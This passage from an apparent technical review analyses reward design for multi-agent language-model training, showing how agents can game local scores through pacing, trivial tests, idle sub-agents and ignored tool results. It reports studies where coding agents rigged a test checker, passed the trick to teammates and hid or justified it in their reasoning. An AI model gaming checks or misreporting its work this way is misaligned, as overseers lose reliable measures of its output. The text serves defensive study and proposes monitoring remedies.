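For the coder's final programs, $w$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.8. The hidden loss is at most about 11 percentage points of pass rate at $\alpha = 1$ and about 4 points at $\alpha = 4$. These limits apply to average rewards before normalization, which can magnify differences in format.

The tester's local score does not include the team reward. If its weights sum to one, $c$ is 0 and $w$ is 1, so the limit is $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the tester could get a higher total even if the team's pass rate fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 would reduce the limit to 10 percentage points, but only if the candidate tests received different team rewards. Otherwise, the team-reward term would cancel.

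## How agents can raise local scores without helping the team

Training makes an agent better at raising its reward, so if a component score can rise without useful work, the agent may learn to raise it that way. Designers can find many of these loopholes by reading the formulas before training starts, and experiments on other systems show which kinds agents have used.

### Loopholes in the published components

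The loopholes in this part follow from the formulas that Zhao and colleagues publish for AT-GRPO, not from observations of training. The trained teams did improve on new puzzles and programs.

In Sokoban, a planner that walks back and forth without touching a box makes valid, legal moves and traps no boxes, so its local score is 1.0 every turn. The tool agent also scores 1.0, because the boxes get no further from the goals. The table shows the totals for a two-box puzzle with neither box on a goal, when the mixing coefficient $\alpha$ is 1.

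| What happens in the turn | Team reward | Planner's total | Tool agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks back and forth | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pushes a box closer to a goal | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pushes a box away from the goals to make room | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Pushes a box onto a goal | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pushes a box into a corner, away from the goals | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Pacing earns as much as a push that brings a box closer, and it carries no risk. Suppose an attempt to solve the whole puzzle in one turn has probability $g$ of succeeding, which adds 1 to the planner's total, and probability $p$ of trapping a box, which subtracts 0.8. On average, the attempt beats pacing only if $g > 0.8p$. A model that solves 2 per cent of puzzles and traps a box in 30 per cent would earn less by trying than by pacing, while one that solves 60 per cent and traps a box in 20 per cent would earn more.

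The published results are consistent with this. The 8-billion-parameter team solved 16 per cent of Sokoban puzzles before training and up to 98 per cent after, while the 1.7-billion-parameter team went from 0 to at most 11.5 per cent. But a model too weak to write a working solver would also score low, so these results are not evidence that the smaller team learned to pace.

The simplest fix is to drop the component, as in the simplified reward, which still worked well for the larger team. Another is to score how many pushes remain in the shortest solution. A program can compute this number for the 6×6 boards in the experiments, but the search takes far more computation on large boards.

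The tool agent in Plan-Path can likewise satisfy its 0.8 component without making progress. An empty list of moves might lose 0.1, since another component requires the simulation to advance. A list that goes up and then back down avoids that loss and scores 1.0.

The Plan-Path team reward would also have a loophole if a designer summed it over turns, because it subtracts nothing when the team moves away from the goal. A team ten squares away could step back one square and then return, earning 0 and then 0.1, and repeat this until the attempt ends. Summing over turns would also favor arriving late. A team that covers nine squares in one turn and the last square in the next would earn $0.9 + 1 = 1.9$, compared with 1 for arriving immediately. AT-GRPO avoids both problems because it compares candidates within a single turn, where stepping away earns less team reward than stepping closer. Anyone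 who reuses the formula with a method that sums rewards over an attempt would have to subtract reward when the team moves away.

In Sudoku, the reasoner's progress component counts filled cells without checking whether the digits are right. On a 4×4 grid with ten empty cells, each new digit is worth 0.05, and avoiding duplicates is worth 0.1. A reasoner that fills six cells correctly and leaves the other four blank has a local score of 0.50. One that writes 1 in all ten cells scores 0.60, even though the grid is useless. Comparing each digit with the solution would prevent this if the puzzle has only one solution.

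The tester's loophole is the most serious because it affects a teammate's work. The tester's prompt asks for a high-quality test, but a trivial but correct test earns full marks if the bug-catching component has zero weight. Programming problems often include a worked example, so the tester could copy it and score 1.0 without finding any bugs.

The mathematics reasoner has less opportunity for this kind of gaming. The formula includes a component for tool use, but Zhao and colleagues set its weight to zero, so the reasoner gets no credit just for calling a tool.

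### When gaming pays

Let $\Delta L$ be the local score that an agent gains by gaming and $\Delta T$ the resulting loss of team reward. Gaming pays when

$$\Delta L > \alpha\,\Delta T$$

Honest work therefore earns more only if $\alpha$ is greater than $\Delta L / \Delta T$.

For example, suppose a tester can write either trivial tests, which are always correct, or probing tests, which have the correct expected output 70 per cent of the time. With weights of 0.2 for a valid test and 0.8 for a correct one, the trivial tests earn 1.0, and the probing tests earn $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.76$ on average. Suppose also that the team's final programs pass 60 per cent of the reference tests after trivial testing and 70 per cent after probing. (These numbers are invented.)

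| | Trivial tests | Probing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Local score | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Team reward | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Total at α = 1 | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| Total at α = 2.4 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Total at α = 4 | 3.40 | 3.56 |

The threshold is $0.24/0.10 = 2.4$. At the published setting of 1, the tester does better by writing trivial tests.

The threshold also depends on the tester's skill. If the team's gain from probing stays at 0.1, a tester whose probing tests are correct 90 per cent of the time loses 0.08 of its local score, so any $\alpha$ above 0.8 is enough. At $\alpha = 1$, the tester gains from probing once more than 87.5 per cent of its probing tests are correct. An unskilled tester may never reach that level, because training steers it towards trivial tests before it has practised much on harder ones.

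A large $\alpha$ brings back the noise that local scores are meant to reduce. If the team reward cancels out when the candidate tests are compared, as it probably does in AT-GRPO, trivial tests still score highest at any $\alpha$.

### Scoring tests by the bugs they catch

A designer can instead change the local score so that trivial tests no longer earn high scores. The mutation-testing component in AT-GRPO's appendix does this by rewarding tests for catching planted errors. It gives full marks for catching 60 per cent of them, perhaps because some do not change a program's behavior, so no test can catch them.

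The mutation score should count only when the reference solution passes the test, but the formula does not include this condition. A test with a wrong expected output fails almost every program, including all the altered ones, so it appears to catch every bug. With the printed weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, such a test scores $0.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.0$, as much as a correct test that catches no bugs. Some mutation-testing tools may already enforce this condition, but the appendix does not describe how the mutation score is computed.

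| Type of test | Mutation score always counts | Counts only if the reference passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, catches nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong expected output | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Correct, catches at least 60% of errors | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Probing tests, correct 70% of the time | 1.56 | 1.32 |

With the safeguard, probing scores higher than writing trivial tests once at least half of the probing tests are correct, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Without it, probing scores higher even when only 10 per cent of its tests are correct, so the coder would receive mostly wrong tests.

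With 20 altered programs, four candidate tests and four turns, mutation testing adds 320 program runs per problem. It also needs a correct reference solution to alter, which many real programming tasks do not have. A high mutation score does not guarantee that a test will help the team, because small planted errors may not resemble a coder's own mistakes.

### Rewards for parallel work

An agent rewarded for a useful habit can keep the habit without achieving its purpose. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, dealt with this risk when it trained Kimi K2.5, a model that can act as an orchestrator. The orchestrator splits a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time. Training updates only the orchestrator, so Moonshot doesn't need to divide credit among the sub-agents.

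In its announcement of the model, Kimi describes a reward with three terms, which has the form

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term measures the quality of the overall result. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tends to fall back on working alone, a failure the announcement calls serial collapse. But an orchestrator can earn this reward by creating sub-agents that do nothing useful. The announcement calls this spurious parallelism and classes it as reward hacking. The finish term therefore rewards sub-agents for completing their assigned tasks.

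An orchestrator could also exploit the finish term by assigning trivial tasks that always succeed. Kimi's designers also measured the length of a run in critical steps, which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel stage. If the orchestrator takes two steps and its three parallel sub-agents take ten, four and four, the length is 12. Adding an idle fourth sub-agent doesn't reduce this number.

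The final safeguard is to phase out the extra rewards. Zhang describes reducing the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality of the result is rewarded. This helps because gaming an extra reward increases the total reward only while that extra reward's weight is above a threshold. If useless sub-agents raise an extra reward by 0.5 and lower the quality of the result by 0.05, the threshold is 0.1.

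Lowering the weight on the extra reward terms may not stop an agent from creating useless sub-agents. If those sub-agents do not affect the result, nothing in the reward discourages them once the extra terms are gone. If training divides by the group's standard deviation, the weight also has to reach exactly zero, because even a tiny weight can control the update when all the results in a group are equally good.

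The Kimi team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), says that using sub-agents cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent and raised item-level F1 from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent. Item-level F1 combines the share of required items the system finds with the share of its reported items that are right. These figures measure the whole arrangement, so they don't show how much the extra rewards, or phasing them out, contributed. Zhang also notes that Moonshot has published too little detail for others to reproduce the training.

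*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test of models as orchestrators, measures both the average number of sub-agents running at once and the speed-up, which is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the actual time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but its speed-up was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest speed-up with only a moderate number. The number of active sub-agents is therefore a poor measure of time saved. These results do not show that the reward led Kimi K2.5 to use sub-agents wastefully, since many other differences between the models could explain the gap.

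### Tool calls that go unused

An agent can also carry out the visible steps of research without using what it finds. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. They studied single agents that answer questions by searching the web and other sources, trained on the common reward

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

One local score for a search agent is a weighted average of a format check on its tool calls and a score for the final answer. Neither component measures whether the agent read its search results, so the agent can get full marks by making a valid search, ignoring the results and answering correctly from memory.

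Ma and colleagues retrained an existing search agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. Web search then made up 94.6 per cent of its calls, and opening the pages it had found only 3.2 per cent. When they replaced the content of tool results with the single word "content", the agent often carried on as if it had found the information. This second test is stronger evidence, because an agent might favor one tool for good reason, but it cannot have learned anything from an empty result. They give one example and describe the pattern as consistent, but do not report a rate.

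Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each tool call, the agent has to state whether the result was helpful and cite the passages it will use. Three rewards depend on these statements:

- The citation reward is +1 for a step if the statement is well formed, consistent and cites passages that exist, and −1 otherwise.
- The evidence reward tests whether the agent's judgment depends on the content. If the agent called a result helpful, the training program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of answering "yes" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent called it unhelpful, the program inserts an invented but relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in that probability.
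- The answer reward combines two scores from a judge model, one for how well the cited passages support the answer and one for whether the answer is correct.

The total is the average of the three rewards. If the format is invalid, the total is −1.

The weights inside the answer reward change during training. The weight on support from the evidence is

$$\alpha_s = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tau - \bar{c}_s)\big)$$

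where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\bar{c}_s$ is a running average of how often the agent answers correctly. The weight is one half when this average equals the threshold $\tau$, and falls as accuracy rises, at a speed set by $\kappa$. Correctness gets the rest of the weight. Unlike a fixed schedule, this rule restores the emphasis on evidence if accuracy drops.

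On seven sets of questions, a judge model accepted more answers from the Proof-of-Use agent than from the retrained DeepResearcher agent, by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points. When Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool on a set of biomedical questions, the original DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8 per cent, while the Proof-of-Use agent's fell only from 45.6 to 43.9. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, because only the Proof-of-Use agent was first trained on examples written by GPT-5. However, training on those examples alone gave much lower scores, which suggests that the reinforcement learning was important.

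An agent can still game the individual rewards. If it calls every result unhelpful and cites nothing, it gets the full citation reward because its statements are consistent. But if its judgment never changes, it gets nothing from the evidence reward, and it has no cited evidence to support its answer. The rewards work as a set partly because the easiest way to satisfy one earns little from the others. Removing the reward for supported answers made training unstable and often led to collapse.

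The method requires a judge model and an extra computation for each altered result. Ma and colleagues altered one step per attempt in their main experiments. Altering two required more computation, but made training more stable and improved the final result. The same test could check whether a planner in a team uses what a search agent reports, although this experiment involved only single agents.

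### Rewarding format only when the task succeeds

Points for valid format are the easiest to earn in most local scores. A designer can withhold these points unless the answer is correct, or require valid format for any reward but give no points for it, as Proof-of-Use does. The table compares these rules for a reward that would otherwise give 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for valid format. In the last column, a correct answer is worth 1.

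| Answer | Weighted sum | Format counts only on success | Invalid format gives −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, valid format | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right, invalid format | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Wrong, valid format | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, invalid format | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If format is rewarded only when the answer is correct, an agent gains nothing from a well-formatted wrong answer. But this rule also removes the only training signal available when every answer in a group is wrong. A model that solves 1 per cent of problems gets no correct answer in about 96 per cent of its groups of four, and learns nothing from them. The entry condition keeps a signal in such groups, because an invalid answer still scores lower than a valid one. However, it also scores a correct answer with a small formatting error lower than a well-formatted wrong answer.

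Making an easy component conditional can also weaken the behavior it was meant to encourage. In the mathematics experiment with GDPO, giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy but made overlong answers much more common.

*GAP* (2025) avoids the choice by teaching format before reinforcement learning begins. It first trains a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate examples of planning and tool use, then leaves format out of the reward. This requires high-quality examples. The reward also does not directly correct the model if its formatting later gets worse, although an answer that a program cannot read will usually score as wrong.

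### Bypassing the checker and passing the trick on

All the safeguards so far depend on a checker that measures success accurately. If an agent can make the checker record a false success, the local score and the team reward both rise. In AT-GRPO, a coder that got a useless program past the tests could earn the full 2.0. The threshold for $\alpha$ does not help here, because the measured team reward has not fallen.

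Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Their standard test program runs files that the coding agent wrote, so a submission can interfere with the run and make failing tests appear to pass. They took four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that had already been given synthetic documents about how the testing environment works, and trained them on hard programming problems with rewards for passing this test program and for using the required reasoning format.

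A stricter checker, used only for auditing, ran each solution in a separate process and compared its answers as text. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it contained a known trick, passed the standard checker and failed the stricter one. All four models learned to use such tricks. In a related experiment, the instructions described the tricks, and forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced their use but did not stop it.

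They then let two of the trained models work with other models that had not learned the tricks. These teammates received no further training, so anything they picked up came from the text they were given. When teammates saw ten passing programs that the trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B model had written for other problems, the results varied greatly between teammate models. The table also covers two other arrangements with the same trained model. In one, teammates that failed at first could revise their code after seeing the test results. In the other, the trained model wrote only plans in ordinary language, and both it and its teammates could revise.

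| Teammate | Sees ten programs | Ten programs, then feedback after failure | Follows the source's plans, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | not tested |

The first column gives the share of submissions that were confirmed hacks. The second gives the share of initially failed problems on which the teammate later produced at least one confirmed hack, and the third gives the corresponding share of all problems. Because the denominators differ, only comparisons within a column are exact. Even so, a model that rarely hacks by one route can hack often by another. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the trick at first but often did after its own solution had failed. With an untrained planner, the rate in the last column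 was at most 1 per cent for every teammate.

The trick can also outlast the agent that introduced it. Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of agents, each of which saw $k$ passing programs from the agent before it. If a small fraction $x$ of these programs are hacks, about $kx$ of the agents see one. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that such an agent adopts the trick, and $u_0$ the chance that an agent passes without having seen any hack. The next fraction is then approximately $\mathcal{R}x$, with

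$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

The trick spreads if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For example, with five programs to look at and a 10 per cent chance of adoption, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.63 on tasks that agents solve 80 per cent of the time and 1.67 on tasks they solve 30 per cent of the time. It is higher on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the trick. In the experiments, one trick became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, and the code comments justifying it became more persuasive.

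Agents also passed tricks on through a shared memory of earlier submissions. When another model assigned the work, it sometimes chose the hacking agent over an otherwise identical honest one, because the hacking agent had a better record of passing tests.

AT-GRPO could make this kind of spread more likely because it continues each attempt from the candidate with the highest reward. If each of the coder's four candidates has a 10 per cent chance of containing a successful hack, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one does. The teammate then sees the hacked version, unless a program without a hack also passes every test. This estimate is calculated from the selection rule, and Hu and colleagues did not test AT-GRPO.

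The reported rates also do not estimate how often hacking would arise in ordinary training, because the checker was deliberately weak and the source models were taught about it. Models trained on only the documents, or only with reinforcement learning, passed on almost nothing.

#### Reviewing code before accepting it

Hu and colleagues tested two forms of review. In the first, the coder had to check whether its own program really solved the problem and then resubmit it. This reduced hacking in every model they tested, but most of the models still produced some hacks.

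In the second, a separate model accepted or rejected each program. These verifiers blocked most hacks, and some let through almost none when the team received their rejections as feedback. But most verifiers accepted more hacks when also shown that the program had passed the standard checker, so hiding that result is an easy improvement.

Even the strictest verifiers rejected some genuine solutions. This wastes good work and removes honest programs that would otherwise dilute the hacks. If a verifier blocks a share $b$ of hacks and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of honest programs, $\mathcal{R}$ is multiplied by $(1-b)/(1-f)$. With $b$ at 90 per cent and $f$ at 20 per cent, the earlier value of 1.67 falls to 0.21, so the trick dies out, but the team loses a fifth of its honest programs.

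### When solver and verifier share a model

A team often uses the same base model to write solutions and to check them. The two roles could converge during training, with the verifier learning to approve what the solver tends to produce. Experiments support some parts of this concern, but others are still conjecture.

Hu and colleagues found that a model can judge its own work too leniently. Their trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still identified the tricks as reward hacking when asked about them, but it described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking. Self-review also left some hacks in place. These results show that a model's judgments of its own work may be unreliable, but they don't show that joint training makes those judgments steadily worse.

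Shared mistakes alone can make agreement misleading. Suppose two mathematics agents each answer 60 per cent of problems correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will rarely give the same wrong answer. But if they succeed and fail on the same problems, and give the same wrong answer half of the time that they fail, they agree on 80 per cent of problems, and a quarter of those answers are wrong. Training that rewarded agreement would not correct these shared mistakes.

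AT-GRPO limits the incentive to drift by scoring work against reference tests, solutions and answers instead of rewarding agreement. But the team still stops once its members agree. Zhao and colleagues found that teams needed fewer turns as training went on and took this as direct evidence of better collaboration. Teams would also stop sooner if the tests got easier or if two mathematics agents learned to make the same mistakes, so the number of turns alone can't show that collaboration improved. The rise in accuracy on separate benchmarks does support their interpretation.

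CURE, another system in their comparison, trains one shared model to write both code and unit tests. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on CodeContests from 22.8 to 25.9 per cent. Joint training therefore does not have to harm the solver, though we cannot tell from final accuracy whether the tests became easier.

A designer who lacks reference answers could use a verifier from a different model family or keep the verifier's parameters fixed. Running a second model takes more compute, and the two models may still share errors because of similar training data. A fixed verifier cannot drift, but the solver can learn its weaknesses, and the verifier will not improve in response.

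### Held-out measures and monitoring by component

A held-out measure is a test of the team's result that is not used in training. If the training reward rises while the held-out measure stays flat or falls, the agents are probably gaming the reward, or at least learning something that does not generalize.

An audit can differ from the training reward and still miss some exploits. The strict checker of Hu and colleagues blocked the known tricks but used the same test inputs as the standard checker, so some Qwen models still passed by writing the expected outputs directly into their programs. Catching this requires new inputs. With ten reference tests, a designer might train on seven and hold back three, but the reward and the audit would then each use fewer tests and be noisier. If the designer also uses the held-out tests to choose between versions of a model, those tests gradually become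 another target and are no longer an independent check.

A held-out measure can reveal a problem without showing which agent caused it. To find the agent, the designer has to record each component of the local scores separately. If a tester's total stays at 0.9, the total alone doesn't show whether the tester is writing better tests or only easier ones. Each local score also needs a second measurement that gaming the score would not improve.

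| Agent | What to record beside the local score |
|---|---|
| Sokoban planner | Share of turns in which it pushes a box |
| Plan-Path tool agent | Net progress over the whole attempt |
| Tester | Share of planted errors caught, and tests copied from the problem statement |
| Coder | Pass rate on held-out tests in a separate process |
| Search agent | Share of calls to each tool, and whether answers change when results do |
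| Orchestrator | Time saved compared with working in sequence |

Ma and colleagues measured the entropy of tool calls, which is 1 when an agent uses all its tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. For three tools with shares of 94.6, 3.2 and 2.2 per cent, it is about 0.22. Entropy fell throughout training for the DeepResearcher agent with the larger tool set, but settled at an intermediate level for Proof-of-Use. A low value is only a reason to look more closely, since some tasks need just one tool.

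Most of these records take little computation, because the training program already has the component scores. Most of the effort goes into having people read samples of the agents' work when a number looks wrong. Reading the agents' explanations isn't enough. In about 30 per cent of confirmed hacks by the two Qwen models, and nearly all of those by the Llama and Gemma models, the written reasoning either left out the trick or presented it as legitimate. Hu and colleagues found those hacks by examining and rerunning the code.

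## What experiments show about local scores

Zhao and colleagues did not train the same team with and without local scores, which would have tested the scores directly. They matched the rewards across their main comparisons, so the results measure the effects of adding a second agent, training the agents together and grouping the candidates fairly. One smaller experiment changes the reward, but only on the puzzles.

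### What produced AT-GRPO's gains

The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters for 150 updates, with extended reasoning mode turned off. Each agent wrote four candidates per turn for up to four turns, and the mixing coefficient $\alpha$ stayed at 1. The table gives the larger model's results as percentages. The AT-GRPO team has a separate model for each role.

| Task | One agent, untrained | One agent, trained | Team, untrained | Team, plain GRPO | Team, AT-GRPO |
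|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 48.0 | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 12.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 22.8 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| APPS | 30.2 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 15.8 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
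| OlympiadBench | 55.0 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.6 |

The paper's headline result for this model is that the AT-GRPO team beats a single trained agent by an average of 7.6 points in coding and 17.9 in mathematics. Much of that gap exists before the team is trained. In coding, the untrained team already leads the trained single agent by 5.1 points, and training adds 2.6. In mathematics, it leads by 7.8 points, and training adds 10.2. With the smaller model, training accounts for nearly all of the team's 3.9-point gain in coding, because the untrained team is barely better than the trained single agent.

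The untrained team's lead may come as much from running code as from having a second agent. The mathematics team includes an agent that writes and runs Python, while the single agent only reasons in words. The coding team sees what its program printed for the tester's input, while the single coder gets no such feedback. Extra turns without feedback did not help. The single untrained 8-billion-parameter agent's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 22.8 to 7.8 per cent when it repeatedly revised its own programs. After training, it scored 16.8 per cent with revision and 25.7 per cent without.

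Plain GRPO lowered the larger team's score on all six coding and mathematics sets, apparently with the same local scores that AT-GRPO used. Good local scores therefore don't make up for comparing responses to different prompts. The harm isn't inevitable, though, since the smaller team's score fell on only one of the six sets under plain GRPO.

Comparisons with other published systems also combine the effects of a team's design and its training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a team built on the small model Phi-3-mini scored 84.4 per cent before any training, above the 81.0 per cent of MAPoRL, a trained system in which agents with identical roles debate each other. Training with AT-GRPO then raised the team's score to 88.7 per cent. Zhao and colleagues make four such comparisons, two in mathematics and two in coding, in which training their team added 2.7 to 4.9 points.

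The paper also reports results on AIME 2024 for larger teams, with several reasoners, several tool agents and a judge that combines their answers. Accuracy rose from 18.2 to 47.7 per cent as the team grew, while plain GRPO levelled off at 34.1 per cent with seven agents. But the two-agent team in the table did better, reaching 57.0 per cent on the same problems. The paper gives no component scores for a judge, so it is unclear what local score, if any, the judge received.

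### Training together or apart

The clearest evidence for joint training comes from Plan-Path with the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues trained two agents, each in a single-agent setting, and then put them in a team.

| Plan-Path, 1.7 billion parameters | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 5 |
| Each agent trained alone, tested alone | 11 and 14.5 |
| Agents trained alone, tested as a team | 16 |
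| Agents trained together with AT-GRPO | 96 |
| The same agents with their roles swapped | 6 |

Training the agents separately raised the team's success rate from 10 to 16 per cent, while training them together raised it to 96 per cent. Most of the gain from training together doesn't depend on AT-GRPO's special grouping, because a team trained together with plain GRPO reached 82 per cent.

Joint training lets the agents practice the handover between them, where the planner has to find any errors in the tool agent's code and output. An agent trained alone never sees a teammate's mistakes. The rewards were nominally the same in both settings, so the 80-point gap can't be attributed to local scores. Local scores may work better when agents train together, but testing that would require a jointly trained team without local scores.

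The fall to 6 per cent after the swap shows that the two models had specialised. Different local scores for the two roles may have contributed to this, but the roles also had different prompts and training data, either of which could have had the same effect.

The planner probably learned to push boxes from the team reward rather than from its local score. In the paper's sample transcripts of one Sokoban puzzle, the tool agent computes a correct path for the box. Before training, the planner follows that path itself, walks into a wall and never reaches the box. After training, it walks around behind the box and pushes it along the path. The planner's local score has no component for moving a box and deducts only 0.1 for hitting a wall. The planner's reward for getting a box to its goal comes from the team reward.

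A coding transcript suggests the opposite. Before training, the tester once leaves out the expected output and once gives the right answer, 77, with the wrong labels. After training, it writes the same test with the correct labels. Only the format improves in this example, and the tester's local score rewards format directly. Both examples are consistent with the formulas, but one of each kind can't establish a pattern.

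### Removing the detailed components

Only one experiment changes the reward. It replaces the detailed components with the simplified reward described earlier, which the paper calls "outcome-only" because it scores only success and valid format. The table gives the results for the larger model in per cent.

| Puzzle | Untrained team | Simplified reward | Detailed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
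| Sudoku | 72.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Plan-Path | 71.0 | 89.0 | 93.0 |

The untrained scores come from the paper's main results because its table for this experiment appears to swap the Sokoban and Sudoku baselines, listing 72 per cent for Sokoban and 16 for Sudoku. The error probably affects only the baselines, since the trained scores match the main results for a team with one shared model. The simplified reward raised the Sokoban score by 77 points from the baseline in the main results, but the rise looks like only 21 points from the baseline in this table.

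Zhao and colleagues conclude that dense rewards speed up learning but are not necessary. The table contains only final scores. These support the conclusion that dense rewards are not necessary for a capable model on these three puzzles, but they don't show whether learning was faster.

The experiment is also weak evidence about local scores in particular. In Sokoban and Plan-Path, it changed both the local scores and the team reward. The detailed team reward rewards each box on a goal or each step closer, while the simplified one rewards only finishing. The small losses of 3 and 4 points could come from either change. In Sudoku, the team reward was already 1 or 0, so only the local score changed, but both versions solved almost every puzzle, so their results could hardly differ.

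The losses may be due to chance. All the puzzle scores in the paper are multiples of half a point, which fits a test set of about 200 puzzles. With 200 puzzles, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points for Sokoban and 2.9 for Plan-Path, so chance alone could produce gaps of 3 and 4 points. Variation between training runs would add further uncertainty.

Detailed components should matter most when success is rare, but the experiment did not test that case. If each candidate succeeds 71 per cent of the time, as the untrained team did on Plan-Path, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of four contain no success. At 16 per cent, the rate on Sokoban, about half contain none. The smaller model solved no Sokoban puzzles before training, so a reward for success alone would have given it nothing to learn from at first. With detailed rewards, it reached 10 to 11.5 per cent. Testing whether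 it would have stayed at zero without them would be more informative than testing whether a strong model drops from 96 to 93 per cent.

The experiments also leave out coding and mathematics. In coding, the tester's work is the hardest to judge from the team reward, because its four candidate tests probably all receive the same reward. The tester would then learn only from a format check, which could not teach it to write correct or demanding tests. A coding experiment would therefore test the components where they could help most.

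Even the simplified reward keeps a full-weight format score. No version of the experiment removed the local score, removed the team reward, changed $\alpha$ or changed a component's weight, so the results don't show whether 0.8 and 0.2 are good weights or whether the weights matter.

### Teams trained on a joint reward alone

Liu and colleagues, whose pair of coding models appeared earlier, use no local scores. Their method, Multi-Agent GRPO (MAGRPO), gives both agents one joint reward. They argue that rewards for individual agents take careful manual design, that designers rarely justify them well, and that conflicting incentives can hinder coordination. They add that agents learning independently aren't guaranteed to converge, because each one's teammates keep changing.

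They tested it on HumanEval and on CoopHumanEval, their own set of problems that can be divided between a helper function and a main function. The table gives the percentage of tests passed. In the two-turn version, the agents revise their code after feedback on errors.

| Method | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Two 3-billion-parameter models, untrained, in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| One 7-billion-parameter model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 |
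| One 7-billion-parameter model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO, two turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

A joint reward was enough to teach two small models to write code that fits together. On the problems that could be divided, the pair passed more tests than a single trained model with slightly more parameters than the two combined. The two-turn comparison is less fair because the single model had only one turn and no feedback.

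Liu and colleagues did not train a pair on individual rewards, so the experiment does not show which kind of reward works better. They argue against individual rewards by pointing to the effort of designing them and to the small game described earlier.

Their joint reward also took a good deal of design. In coding, the program runs its checks in order and stops scoring when a submission fails a required one. In a task where two agents write a short and a long summary of the same Reddit post, the reward depends on three things:

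- The long summary should be 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the short one for full marks on length, and use at least twice as many different words.
- The two should share some vocabulary.
- The agents should use transition words from several of 12 categories, with a score of $\min(0.6\log(n+1), 1)$ for $n$ categories.

Training raised the pair's total on this reward from 23.2 to 94.5 per cent of the maximum. But no component compares the summaries with the post, so two fluent summaries of a different post could get the maximum reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such simple rewards may lead to reward hacking. With one joint reward, the designer doesn't have to write a separate score for each agent, but a component that measures the wrong thing is just as harmful in a joint reward as in a local one.

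A high joint reward also does not mean that both agents contributed. The cooperation score on HumanEval, which rewards a main function for calling the helper and for containing substantial logic of its own, rose from 22.7 to 83.4 per cent. One common pattern to emerge was a fallback, in which the main function calls the helper but also contains a complete solution in case the helper fails. In one published example, the helper crashes when it compares a number with text, and the main function then does the whole job. That program is more robust than the helper alone, but it would earn points for cooperation even if the helper never worked. A local score based on tests of the helper's own function would reveal such failures, though someone would first have to decide what the helper should do.

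#### A critic instead of local scores

Local scores are used partly because the team reward is noisy, but there are other ways to reduce that noise. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the joint reward and brings back the critic, the second network that GRPO had removed. The critic estimates how much reward the team can still expect from its current position. An agent's update then depends on whether a turn went better or worse than the estimate, so the agent can be updated before the attempt ends.

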